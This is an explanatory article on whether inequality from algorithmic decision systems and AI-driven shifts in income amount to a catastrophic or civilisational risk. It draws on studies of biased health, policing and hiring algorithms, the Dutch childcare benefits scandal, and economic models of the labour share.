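# Inequality Produced by Algorithmic Systems as a Catastrophic or Civilisational Risk

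## What the claim says and what would make it true

Companies and governments use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan, medical care or a welfare payment. AI is also changing how income is divided among workers, owners and countries. Some researchers argue that the resulting inequality could become large, widespread and lasting enough to rank with catastrophic risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Others accept much of the evidence but reject the label "catastrophic risk", and instead see the inequality as a serious injustice or as a condition that leaves societies more exposed to other disasters.

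An *algorithmic system* is software that makes, ranks or shapes decisions about people or work, from a scoring formula with a handful of inputs to a general-purpose AI model. Many of the systems that critics write about contain a predictive model. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and former hedge fund analyst, describes such a model in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) as "an abstract representation of some process". She writes that the builders of harmful models often have no data on the behaviour they want to predict, so they use stand-ins called proxies. For example, a lender might judge an applicant by her postcode or her language patterns.

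### Four meanings of inequality

"Inequality" has at least four meanings in this debate, and writers sometimes use evidence about one to support a claim about another.

*Unequal treatment by decision systems* occurs when software wrongly refuses, flags or penalises members of one group more often than members of other groups. Researchers look for it by comparing outcomes and errors between groups.

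Economists measure *unequal income and wealth* with the *Gini coefficient*, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). For income, it equals the average gap between all pairs of people divided by twice the average income. Suppose everyone earns the same, and AI then doubles the earnings of half the population and leaves the rest unchanged. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to about 0.17, although nobody has become poorer. Economists also track the *labour share* and the *capital share*, the parts of national income that go to workers as pay and to the owners of assets.

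Unequal access to technology concerns who can use AI and whose lives are represented in the data. *Global AI Ethics* (Hagerty and Rubinov, 2019) cites an estimate that an average American household can generate a data point every six seconds. The average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people lacked internet access, generated none.

*Unequal political power* means that a few people or firms can decide matters for everyone else. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) give an example from Australia in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. In February 2021, the Australian government proposed to make platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, before the sides reached a deal.

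These four can change independently. When a biased hiring model turns down a qualified applicant, somebody else usually gets the job, so the model can wrong a whole group of people while the Gini coefficient hardly changes. Automation could shift a great deal of income from wages to profits without any software treating anyone unfairly. Risk researchers still often combine them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a single category for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits".

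### What counts as a catastrophe

A *global catastrophic risk* is the possibility of an event or process that seriously damages human well-being worldwide. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) say the term has no sharp definition but offer a rough scale. A disaster that kills 10 million people or causes 10 trillion dollars of economic loss counts, even if some region escapes, while one that kills 10,000 people or causes 10 billion dollars of loss does not. They deliberately leave the range in between vague. Some lawmakers have since set their own thresholds.

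Most of their examples, such as the Black Death, the Spanish flu and the two world wars, are sudden or at least have dates. But their list also includes Stalinist totalitarianism and the famines in British India, and they say it could be much longer depending on how one classifies "chronic conditions". A slow harm can therefore qualify, but it is harder to count. Poverty shortens lives alongside many other causes, and a trillion dollars that moves from workers to shareholders is not lost in the way that a destroyed city is.

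Bostrom and Cirkovic also classify risks by scope and intensity. Under this scheme, a global catastrophic risk must affect a large part of humanity, and its intensity must be at least "endurable", which they define as significant harm that does not completely destroy quality of life. The claim could meet this standard more easily, because inequality that seriously harmed people on every continent could qualify without a countable death toll.

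*Existential risk* is a much narrower category. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines it as a threat of the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or of the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, writes of "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". On both definitions, an existential catastrophe could leave billions of people alive. Bostrom's four classes are extinction, permanent stagnation, later ruin after a good start, and flawed realization, in which humanity reaches the height of its technology in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Extreme inequality would most naturally belong under flawed realization, as a world where the benefits of vast productive power permanently reach only a few people.

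The words "for good" limit the definition to permanent losses. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, includes a world locked into a failed state and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, but he leaves out "new dark ages", terrible though they would be. *Civilisational risk* therefore needs a separate definition. It is the possibility that organised society collapses or is lastingly damaged, whether or not humanity survives. A collapse that took three centuries to repair would be a civilisational catastrophe but not, by Ord's definition, an existential one.

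A *risk factor* is a condition that makes catastrophes more likely or worse without being one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could push governments to build and use weapons that would. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord suggested measuring a risk factor by how far total existential risk would fall if the factor were removed for a century. He put the total risk at one in six and guessed that removing great-power war would reduce it by about a tenth, or one in sixty. The contributions of different factors overlap, so they need not add up to the total.

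Ord called this way of thinking "dangerous". Almost everything a society cares about has some effect on its ability to handle a crisis, so people can relabel work they already favour as catastrophe prevention. Work on inequality is easy to relabel this way, so anyone who calls inequality a risk factor should estimate, at least roughly, how much risk it adds.

### Where the claim came from

O'Neil's 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction* gave the debate much of its vocabulary. The title refers to models that are opaque to the people they affect, do damage, and operate at scale. O'Neil writes that scale turns such models "from local nuisances into tsunami forces". For example, a scoring model that many lenders use can harm everyone with the same profile, while a prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants he or she handles.

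In Loyola University Chicago's review of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, the philosopher Owen King explains one of Cathy O'Neil's main examples, software used to decide where police patrol. The model recommends patrols in a poor neighbourhood because past arrests there were frequent. Officers there see more minor offences and make more arrests. The police department feeds those arrests back into the model, which then recommends still more patrols. This is a *feedback loop*, a process whose output becomes its later input, so that an early difference can grow. O'Neil contrasts it with baseball statistics, where analysts learn from a dozen or so games a day which of their predictions were wrong.

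King also notes that her definition doesn't explain why harmful models arise, and that the damage she describes is usually accidental and often has little to do with discrimination. Her chapter on college rankings, for instance, is about universities that chase a published score and raise the cost of education without improving it.

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, moved the discussion to the welfare state in *Automating Inequality* (2018). Her best-known case is Indiana, which replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres. Eubanks told NPR in an interview about the book that the state issued a million benefit denials in the first three years, 54% more than in the three years before. The state cut off Omega Young's Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, for "failure to cooperate" after she missed a renewal appointment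 because she was in hospital with ovarian cancer. She died on March 1, 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day.

The Indiana figures show how quickly an administrative change can reach a whole state, but they do not separate wrongful denials from justified ones, and some of the damage surely came from dismissing the caseworkers, regardless of the software. It is also unclear how much of the harm the algorithms caused in Eubanks's two other cases. In Los Angeles an algorithm ranked homeless people for housing, but the city had about 58,000 of them and far too few homes, so even a perfect ranking would have left most of them without one. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model that predicted child abuse used repeated calls to a hotline as a proxy for mistreatment, and callers reported black and biracial families about three and a half times as often as white ones.

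Meanwhile, a separate group of scholars was studying extinction and collapse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen date that field to an article Bostrom published in 2002. They observe that its work on AI mostly assumed machines of at least human ability, while researchers who studied the fairness of existing systems "rarely, if ever" discussed existential threats. The two groups have also quarrelled over whose subject deserves the attention. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connect the subjects by proposing that already documented effects of AI, especially on the balance of power and the quality of information, could raise the probability of nuclear war, pandemics and other known dangers. In their position paper, they trace possible causal paths but do not estimate how strong any of them is, or whether the benefits of AI might outweigh them.

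Hagerty and Rubinov had already made a bolder claim in 2019, with fewer steps in the argument. They reviewed more than 800 academic works and concluded that AI entrenches social divides around the world, as it does in the United States. They wrote that any such amplification can increase instability, "putting entire societies at risk". They acknowledged that their evidence was thin. They found little systematic research on the social effects of AI anywhere, and filled the gap with studies of mobile phones, social media and surveillance cameras.

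*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) adds that inequality could persist "for a very long time" if the rich and powerful keep collecting the benefits of AI while the poor lack access to them and bear more of the harm. In the extreme case it describes, a small group gains unprecedented power and uses it to subjugate everyone else.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, these writings suggest an argument that no single one of them makes in full:

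1. Algorithmic systems amplify inequality.
2. They do so across whole populations.
3. The resulting harm is vast in itself, or it makes other catastrophes likelier.
4. The inequality is hard to reverse.

The claim that algorithms amplify inequality is stronger than the claim that they are biased. Eubanks says that human prejudice produced deep inequalities in public assistance for decades, and that automated systems "don't actually remove that bias, they simply move it". If they only move it, replacing biased officials with an equally biased model leaves inequality roughly unchanged. Step 1 therefore requires a comparison with whatever the software replaced, or evidence of a gap that widens over time, as in the policing example.

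The scale in step 2 could come from one very large system or from many similar ones. An applicant rejected by one employer's software can normally try the next employer. Under *algorithmic monoculture*, where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, the next employer rejects her too. AI can affect wages and profits without monoculture, since competition can push firms to automate even if they all buy different software.

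Step 3 contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the harm is vast in itself, which requires showing how many people suffer and how badly. The second is that the harm makes other catastrophes more likely, which requires showing how inequality could lead to war, collapse or a failed response to an emergency. Fairly moderate inequality might be enough to have these effects.

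Step 4 is about societies, so individual cases can mislead. Indiana reversed its decision about Omega Young, but too late for her. Many wrongs are irreversible for the person who suffers them even though the institution responsible can still be reformed. *Lock-in* is a state of society that becomes extremely hard to change, possibly for many generations. It would require voters, courts and legislatures to lose the ability to correct the system, perhaps because the people who profit from it control them.

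Someone who gives each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 24% chance. But some conclusions don't require all four steps.

### Three possible conclusions

The inequality might be *a catastrophe in its own right*. For it to be a global catastrophe, the first two steps must hold and the harm must be on roughly the scale Bostrom and Cirkovic describe. The harm need not be permanent, since the Spanish flu ended and still counts. An existential catastrophe must be permanent, and the harm must also reach the level Bostrom calls "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life.

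Inequality might instead be *a risk factor*, meaning that it makes some other disaster more likely. Its size would then matter less than how much it raises that probability. If it raised the probability of a disaster from 1% to 1.1%, it would add one chance in a thousand, and how much that matters depends on how bad the disaster would be. The inequality would also have to last long enough to overlap with the danger it aggravates, but it need not be permanent.

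Or it might be *a grave injustice that is neither*. This conclusion can stand even if all four steps fail. What happened to Omega Young was wrong whether or not Indiana's system widened any gap, spread to other states or weakened American society. A government doesn't need a forecast of collapse to justify stopping wrongful denials of medical care.

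## How automated decisions deepen existing disadvantage

Researchers have studied several ways software can deepen inequality beyond passing on the prejudices of the officials it replaces. Developers sometimes train a model to predict the wrong thing. A model's decisions can generate the data that later guide it. Many organisations can also adopt the same model and repeat its mistakes.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

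American hospitals and insurers run "care management" programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial algorithm, but the researchers had this one's inputs and scores, and the patients' later medical records, from a large academic hospital. The sample covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015.

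The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score, so in effect they had to be sicker to get the same help.

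The developer had left race out of the data. The bias came from the target, the quantity that a model learns to predict. The hospital wanted to know who would be ill, but the algorithm predicted whose care would be expensive. Its cost predictions were fairly even for black and white patients: at the median score, their care in the following year cost $5,147 and $4,995 respectively. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for black patients cost $1,801 less per year because they received less of it. An accurate forecast of cost therefore underestimates how ill black patients are. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat black patients.

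The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. People usually quote this figure, but the simulation used the patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance. The team also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The highest-risk group was 14.1% black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% black when it predicted active chronic conditions. The change made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, who were part of the reason for the programme. The highest-risk group's share of all costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%.

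The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Balch (2024) argues in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* that repairs of this kind miss the root of the problem, which is that large companies own the data, hardware and models and profit from secrecy. Fixing one algorithm, in his view, gives the people it is used on no more power. He offers no measurements, and an 84% reduction is hard to call a failure. But the hospital case supports part of his argument. Independent researchers found the flaw only because they had unusual access, and the manufacturer was free to ignore them.

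The study shows that the software gave scarce help to the wrong people, but not how much sicker the overlooked patients became or whether the hospital had chosen patients more fairly before it bought the software.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

The hospital software carried an existing gap in medical spending into a new decision. A feedback loop can turn a small gap into a large one. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out the mathematics for the policing example that O'Neil made famous. Its simplest model has one officer, two districts and an urn of balls marked A or B. The mix of balls represents the police department's records of past crime.

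1. Each morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the district marked on it, and puts the ball back.
2. If the officer discovers a crime there, the department adds another ball with the same mark.
3. If the officer finds nothing, the urn stays as it was. Nobody learns what happened in the other district.

Suppose that an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to district A and an 11% chance in district B. A department that wanted to match patrols to crime would send about 48% of them to A and 52% to B. The urn does something else. If A's share of the balls is *x*, the probability that the next new ball is marked A is

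0.10*x* / (0.10*x* + 0.11(1 − *x*)).

When the urn is evenly split, this comes to 47.6%, below A's current share of 50%. When A's share has fallen to 40%, it is 37.7%. It is below *x* at every point between 0 and 1, so A's share keeps drifting down. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn eventually sends every patrol to B. B's slightly higher crime rate enters the records twice, because each visit there is more likely to turn up a crime and because the officer visits more often.

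Even when two districts have equal crime rates, the urn settles on a random split that depends on the balls it started with and on luck in the early draws. The department's records could then place most of the crime in one district, and further patrols would never correct them.

However, the proof concerns the very long run. If the crime rates are as close as 10% and 11% and the department keeps every old record, it would typically take more than ten billion times as many records as the urn held at the start for A's share to fall from a half to a tenth. The drift is much faster if the crime rates differ more or if the system discards old records, as real ones often do. In a simulation based on two districts of Oakland, California, the urn lost 1% of its records each round. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier district, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn moved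 towards sending all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it. The researchers also ran PredPol, a commercial policing program, on the Oakland data, and its allocations varied widely from run to run without settling near the right figure.

Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes before they reach the model. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department throws away 90% of the incidents that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. When a share *x* of patrols goes to A, the probability of adding an A ball is *x* × 0.10 × (1 − *x*), and the probability of adding a B ball is (1 − *x*) × 0.11 × *x*. The patrol shares cancel out, so new records from A and B are in the ratio of 10 to 11, the true ratio of crime. In the simulations, both the corrected urn and the corrected version of PredPol moved to about the right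 level. The department only has to filter the data going in, so it needs no access to the program's internal workings.

The correction works only if officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they record more minor offences in poor neighbourhoods than they would for the same behaviour elsewhere, the filtered data still contain that bias. A commander who planned patrols from a paper map of past arrests would also create the same loop, because nothing in the model is specific to software. The evidence for runaway patrols comes from proofs and simulations, which don't measure how far software has shifted policing in any real city.

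Similar loops could arise wherever a decision determines what the decision-maker later learns. An employer sees how well the people it hired perform, and a lender sees whether its borrowers repay, but neither sees how the applicants it rejected would have done. If a model wrongly rejects a group, the decision-maker may therefore never get the data that would reveal the error.

### When every employer uses the same model

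*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) takes the term in its title from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. In hiring, the equivalent of the disease is a flaw in a model that employers share.

Suppose that 10,000 people each apply to five employers, and each employer rejects 30% of them. If the employers decide independently, the probability that all five reject the same person is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, which is about 24 people. If all five use the same model and criterion, they reject the same 3,000 people. Both cases produce 15,000 rejections, but monoculture, the shared use of one model, concentrates them on fewer people. It also helps some applicants, since the number whom all five employers accept rises from about 1,681 to 7,000.

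Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this comparison into a measure. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. A value of 1 means no extra overlap. In the example it is 30% divided by 0.24%, or about 123. They then tested whether failures overlap more when systems share training data or a pre-trained model. Models trained on exactly the same data generally did overlap more, even when their overall error rates were no higher. Models built on the same large pre-trained model gave mixed results, and in an image experiment the models trained from scratch overlapped most. The overlap was consistently greater for individuals than for racial groups, so a bias audit that compares groups can miss a person whom every system rejects.

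Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that even employers can be worse off when they share a more accurate algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, along with any mistake in the ranking, whereas its own evaluator would give it an independent ranking.

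The proof considers an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between using it too and using a human evaluator. A human evaluator's pick has an average quality of *F* if the firm chooses first, *S* if it chooses second after the algorithm, and *T* if it chooses second after another human. Because the firm is indifferent, the two hires have a combined quality of *F* + *S* when both firms use the algorithm. When both use human evaluators, the combined quality is *F* + *T*. *T* is larger than *S* because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms will want to adopt it, although together they would hire better people if both used human evaluators.

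Kleinberg and Raghavan's result depends on assumptions about how rankings go wrong, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm outperforms the human evaluators. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, "welfare" means the total quality of the people hired. That total can stay high while the same applicants are rejected every time, so neither result settles whether monoculture harms job seekers.

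*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how they play online games. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The software recommended rejecting about 42% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those any further. Among people who applied to four positions, it rejected 10% from all four, compared with the roughly 3% expected if decisions were independent and made at the average rejection rate. Among those who applied to ten positions, it rejected 4% from all ten.

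To check whether this happens without a shared vendor, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the rate of rejection by every company was about what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is limited because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Even employers with nothing in common would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and Bana's team had no separate measure of ability, so they cannot say how much of the overlap comes from the software.

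The applicants' options look less bleak in their simulation, which scored 939 applicants with 495 of the company's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But people apply to a handful of similar jobs. If these applicants had applied at random to jobs related to their own, they would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

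The same records also contained racial gaps that did not show in the overall average. American regulators look for "adverse impact", which usually means that one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, well within the limit. When the researchers checked each position separately, about 11% showed adverse impact against black applicants, and these positions received about 26% of all black applicants' applications. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model it built. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation under American law but does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

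### Language models as recruiters

Employers have begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read applications. Buying these models from different suppliers may not fully protect against monoculture, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them, so the mistakes that remain as models improve may become more alike.

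The researchers then had 20 language models rate real résumés and simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a model at random, around 20% got none. All the firms were filling the same job, which makes them more likely to agree on whom to interview than firms in a real job market.

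In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) investigated when in a model's development this agreement arises. They compared ten models before and after post-training, in which developers teach a text-predicting model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, but left the qualifications unchanged. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other candidate.

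Post-training raised the share of candidates the models excluded from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about skills, job history and education, which is what an employer would want. But post-training also lowered the callback rate for older applicants by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones, a shift seen in eight of the ten models. The final models excluded 20.1% of candidates over 40 and 14.5% of those under 40. Tests on one family of models suggested that the age bias came from the step in which a model learns from example answers.

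These percentages are not estimates of how many people will fail to find work, because all ten models judged the same pair of candidates. An excluded candidate therefore lost to the same rival repeatedly, whereas a real applicant faces different rivals at each company. Bone and colleagues also used short structured profiles instead of full résumés, and openly available models small enough to run on a single chip. The finding about age is better supported than the overall exclusion rate, because only the demographic information changed between versions of a candidate.

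Age is also at the centre of the best-known lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in California in 2023. He says that more than 100 employers using its system rejected him, one of them at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that the law could treat Workday as an agent of the employers, which would make it liable for discrimination even though it does not hire anyone for them. In May 2025, the judge allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday said in court filings that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. The company denies that its software discriminates, and the judge did not decide in the 2025 order whether it does. The case is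 relevant to monoculture because Mobley is suing the one supplier that his many rejections had in common.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A rejected job applicant can look for an employer that uses different software, but a family that depends on a state benefit usually has no alternative because only one agency pays it. The Netherlands provides a nationwide example of the possible consequences.

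The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare costs. Between 2005 and 2019, it wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud, and the state later recognised far more victims than that. Officials often demanded that parents repay a whole year's allowance over a small error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of their own contribution. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes or jobs, and marriages broke up under the strain. The national statistics office later counted more than 1,000 children from affected families whom the authorities had placed in care, although the count does not show that the debts were the cause. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state promised each affected family at least €30,000.

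From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to give each application a risk score, which helped determine who came under suspicion. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but was not shown why the model had chosen them and so had little basis for disagreeing with the result.

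But the wrongful accusations began years before the model. The tax authority's all-or-nothing approach to repayment turned small errors into ruinous debts, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that approach until 2019. Officials also targeted families through fraud investigations of particular childcare agencies. The national totals don't separate these families from the ones the model selected. As in Indiana, the software was one part of a harsh administrative system, most of which would have remained without it.

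### Compared with human judgement

Human decision-makers perform poorly in some of these fields, and bail is the best-studied example. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, largely by guessing whether they will return to court or commit another crime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and four other researchers trained a model on several hundred thousand cases from New York City.

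Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers relied on the fact that some judges are stricter than others, although the courts give them similar mixes of cases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the model choose which additional ones to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. Their simulations suggested that the model could cut pretrial misconduct by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 42% with no more misconduct. It could do so while jailing fewer black and Hispanic defendants.

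These gains assume that courts follow the model, which they often don't. Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores from 2011, and the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the requirement increased releases only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Human oversight also made little difference in the hospital that Obermeyer's team studied. Of the patients whom doctors enrolled, 19.2% were black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

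In hiring, whether algorithms discriminate more than human recruiters depends on which inequality one measures. Bone and colleagues cite the experiment with 108 companies, in which employers were about two percentage points less likely to call back applicants with distinctively black names. The language models they tested tended to favour black and female candidates. Replacing human recruiters with such models might narrow or reverse the racial gap while widening the gap between younger and older workers. Field evidence is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less conventional candidates, and other work in which people guided by algorithms discriminated more than people deciding alone.

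Human prejudice also varies from place to place. In the same experiment, about a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the racial bias, so a black applicant whom one company treated unfairly had a reasonable chance of fairer treatment at the next. A shared model could have a smaller average bias than those companies and still leave some people worse off, because they would face the same bias everywhere they applied. But an employer or regulator can test a shared model thousands of times and correct it for everyone at once, whereas retraining every recruiter in the country would take much longer.

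### From single systems to whole populations

These systems reach large populations. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an industry estimate that software of the type they studied scores about 200 million Americans a year, though most of those people were never candidates for extra care. In hiring, Bommasani and Bana's team cite a survey that found more than 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, but an employer that ranks applicants by computer may still read every application.

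Most of these decisions also divide up a fixed number of places, so one person's loss is usually another's gain. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that monoculture can even benefit applicants on average, because those who receive several offers can choose the job they prefer. The losses fall on a smaller group and could be severe, because long unemployment damages health and makes later interviews less likely. No one knows whether hiring software has caused more long-term unemployment. The pymetrics records stop at the recommendation, so they do not show who eventually found work.

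There is even less evidence on whether the harms accumulate across different parts of life. If one model rejects a person for a job, their credit score may fall, and a landlord's software may then turn them down for a flat. If this happened often, modest biases in each system could together exclude people from ordinary life. Testing this would require following the same people through employment, credit, housing and health care, but each study described here follows people through only one of these.

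Most of the measurements also come from the United States and may not apply elsewhere. Hagerty and Rubinov describe a government system in Saudi Arabia that sent a man a text message whenever a woman under his guardianship travelled abroad. The law already gave him control over her travel, so the system could deepen her disadvantage without biased data or faulty predictions. Audits for errors and unequal error rates would have found nothing wrong with it. Estimates based on such audits could therefore understate the harm in countries where the rules themselves are unequal.

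## How AI divides income between workers and owners

Besides helping to decide who gets a job, AI can change how many jobs there are and what they pay. These changes can spread to a whole population through wages and prices.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Many economists who study automation use a *task model*, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in papers such as *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In this model, a job is a set of tasks, each of which a firm can give to a person or a machine. An accounts clerk, for example, enters invoices, chases late payers and explains odd charges to customers. Once software can read invoices, the firm needs fewer hours of clerical work to keep the same accounts, which economists call displacement.

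The software also makes bookkeeping cheaper. The firm may then take on more customers, which creates more of the work that software can't do, and it may need people for new tasks, such as checking the software's entries. Wages rise if this added work outweighs the work lost to the software. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) gives the example of spreadsheets, which took over the simpler parts of accounting and made accountants more productive.

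Wages and the labour share can move in opposite directions. If output per worker doubles from $100 to $200 while the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, average pay still rises from $60 to $90. The labour share falls when a machine takes over a task, because the machine's owner collects the income that a worker used to earn. It rises again when new tasks emerge for people.

### When machines become plentiful

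The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily firms switch between labour and machines. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Firms' spending on machines is price times quantity, so the effect on the labour share depends on whether price or quantity changes more.

Suppose firms pay $40 to the owners of machines for every $60 in wages, and the price of machines then halves relative to wages.

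| Elasticity | Machines per worker | Paid to owners per $60 of wages | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | $28 | 32% |
| 1 | 2 times as many | $40 | 40% |
| 2 | 4 times as many | $80 | 57% |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 1, the lower price of machines and the larger quantity firms use cancel out, so the labour share stays the same. Above 1, firms add machines faster than the price falls, and owners receive a growing share of income. Below 1, plentiful machines make workers relatively scarce, so the labour share rises.

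Economists disagree about the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour for the economy as a whole, and many estimates from past decades are below 1. Those estimates may be a poor guide to AI, because a lathe or a lorry still needs someone to run it, while a program that can do everything a worker does is a near-perfect substitute for that worker.

Workers can lose part of their share even when the elasticity is low, because automation also adds to the list of tasks that machines can do. A formula from Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, separates the two effects. If all the automated tasks in an occupation cost the same to do by machine, the labour share there is

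1 − *a* × *c*¹⁻ˢ.

Here *a* is the weight of the automated tasks in the job, *c* is the machine's cost for a unit of a task divided by the price of the finished product, and *s* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose machines automate half of a job and at first cost only slightly less than the workers, so that *c* is about 1. The labour share drops from 100% to 50%, whatever the elasticity. If *c* then falls to 0.8, the labour share recovers to about 55% with an elasticity of 0.5, but falls further, to 37.5%, with an elasticity of 2.

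### Who owns the machines

A higher capital share increases inequality because the ownership of capital is more uneven than pay. Imagine a country where the top tenth of people own 70% of the capital and earn 30% of the wages. When the capital share is 40%, their share of all income is

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%.

If capital's share of total income rises to 60%, the top tenth's share rises to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. The average person in the top tenth then receives about 10.6 times as much as the average person outside it, up from about 7.7 times, even though the gaps in pay have not changed. The other nine-tenths are poorer than before only if total income has grown by less than about 17%.

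The 70% figure is an illustration, but it is not far from American conditions. Barr reports that the wealthiest tenth of American households hold 59% of all wealth, and the bottom half less than 3%. Share ownership is more concentrated than wealth overall, which includes homes. According to research by the bank Morgan Stanley, described in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the top fifth of earners hold 87% of shares and mutual funds. Their holdings are worth six times their annual pay, compared with about one year's pay for the bottom 40% of earners.

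Taxes can undo much of this. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) divides after-tax income into pay, income from capital, income from selling AI services, and equal payments from the government to everyone. Inequality depends on the tax on each kind of income, how few people receive it, and whether the same people receive every kind. In the imaginary country, if the government taxed capital income at 20% and shared the revenue equally among everyone, the top tenth's share would fall from 54% to about 47%, close to where it started. This assumes that the tax doesn't drive investment away.

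### Smaller gaps between workers

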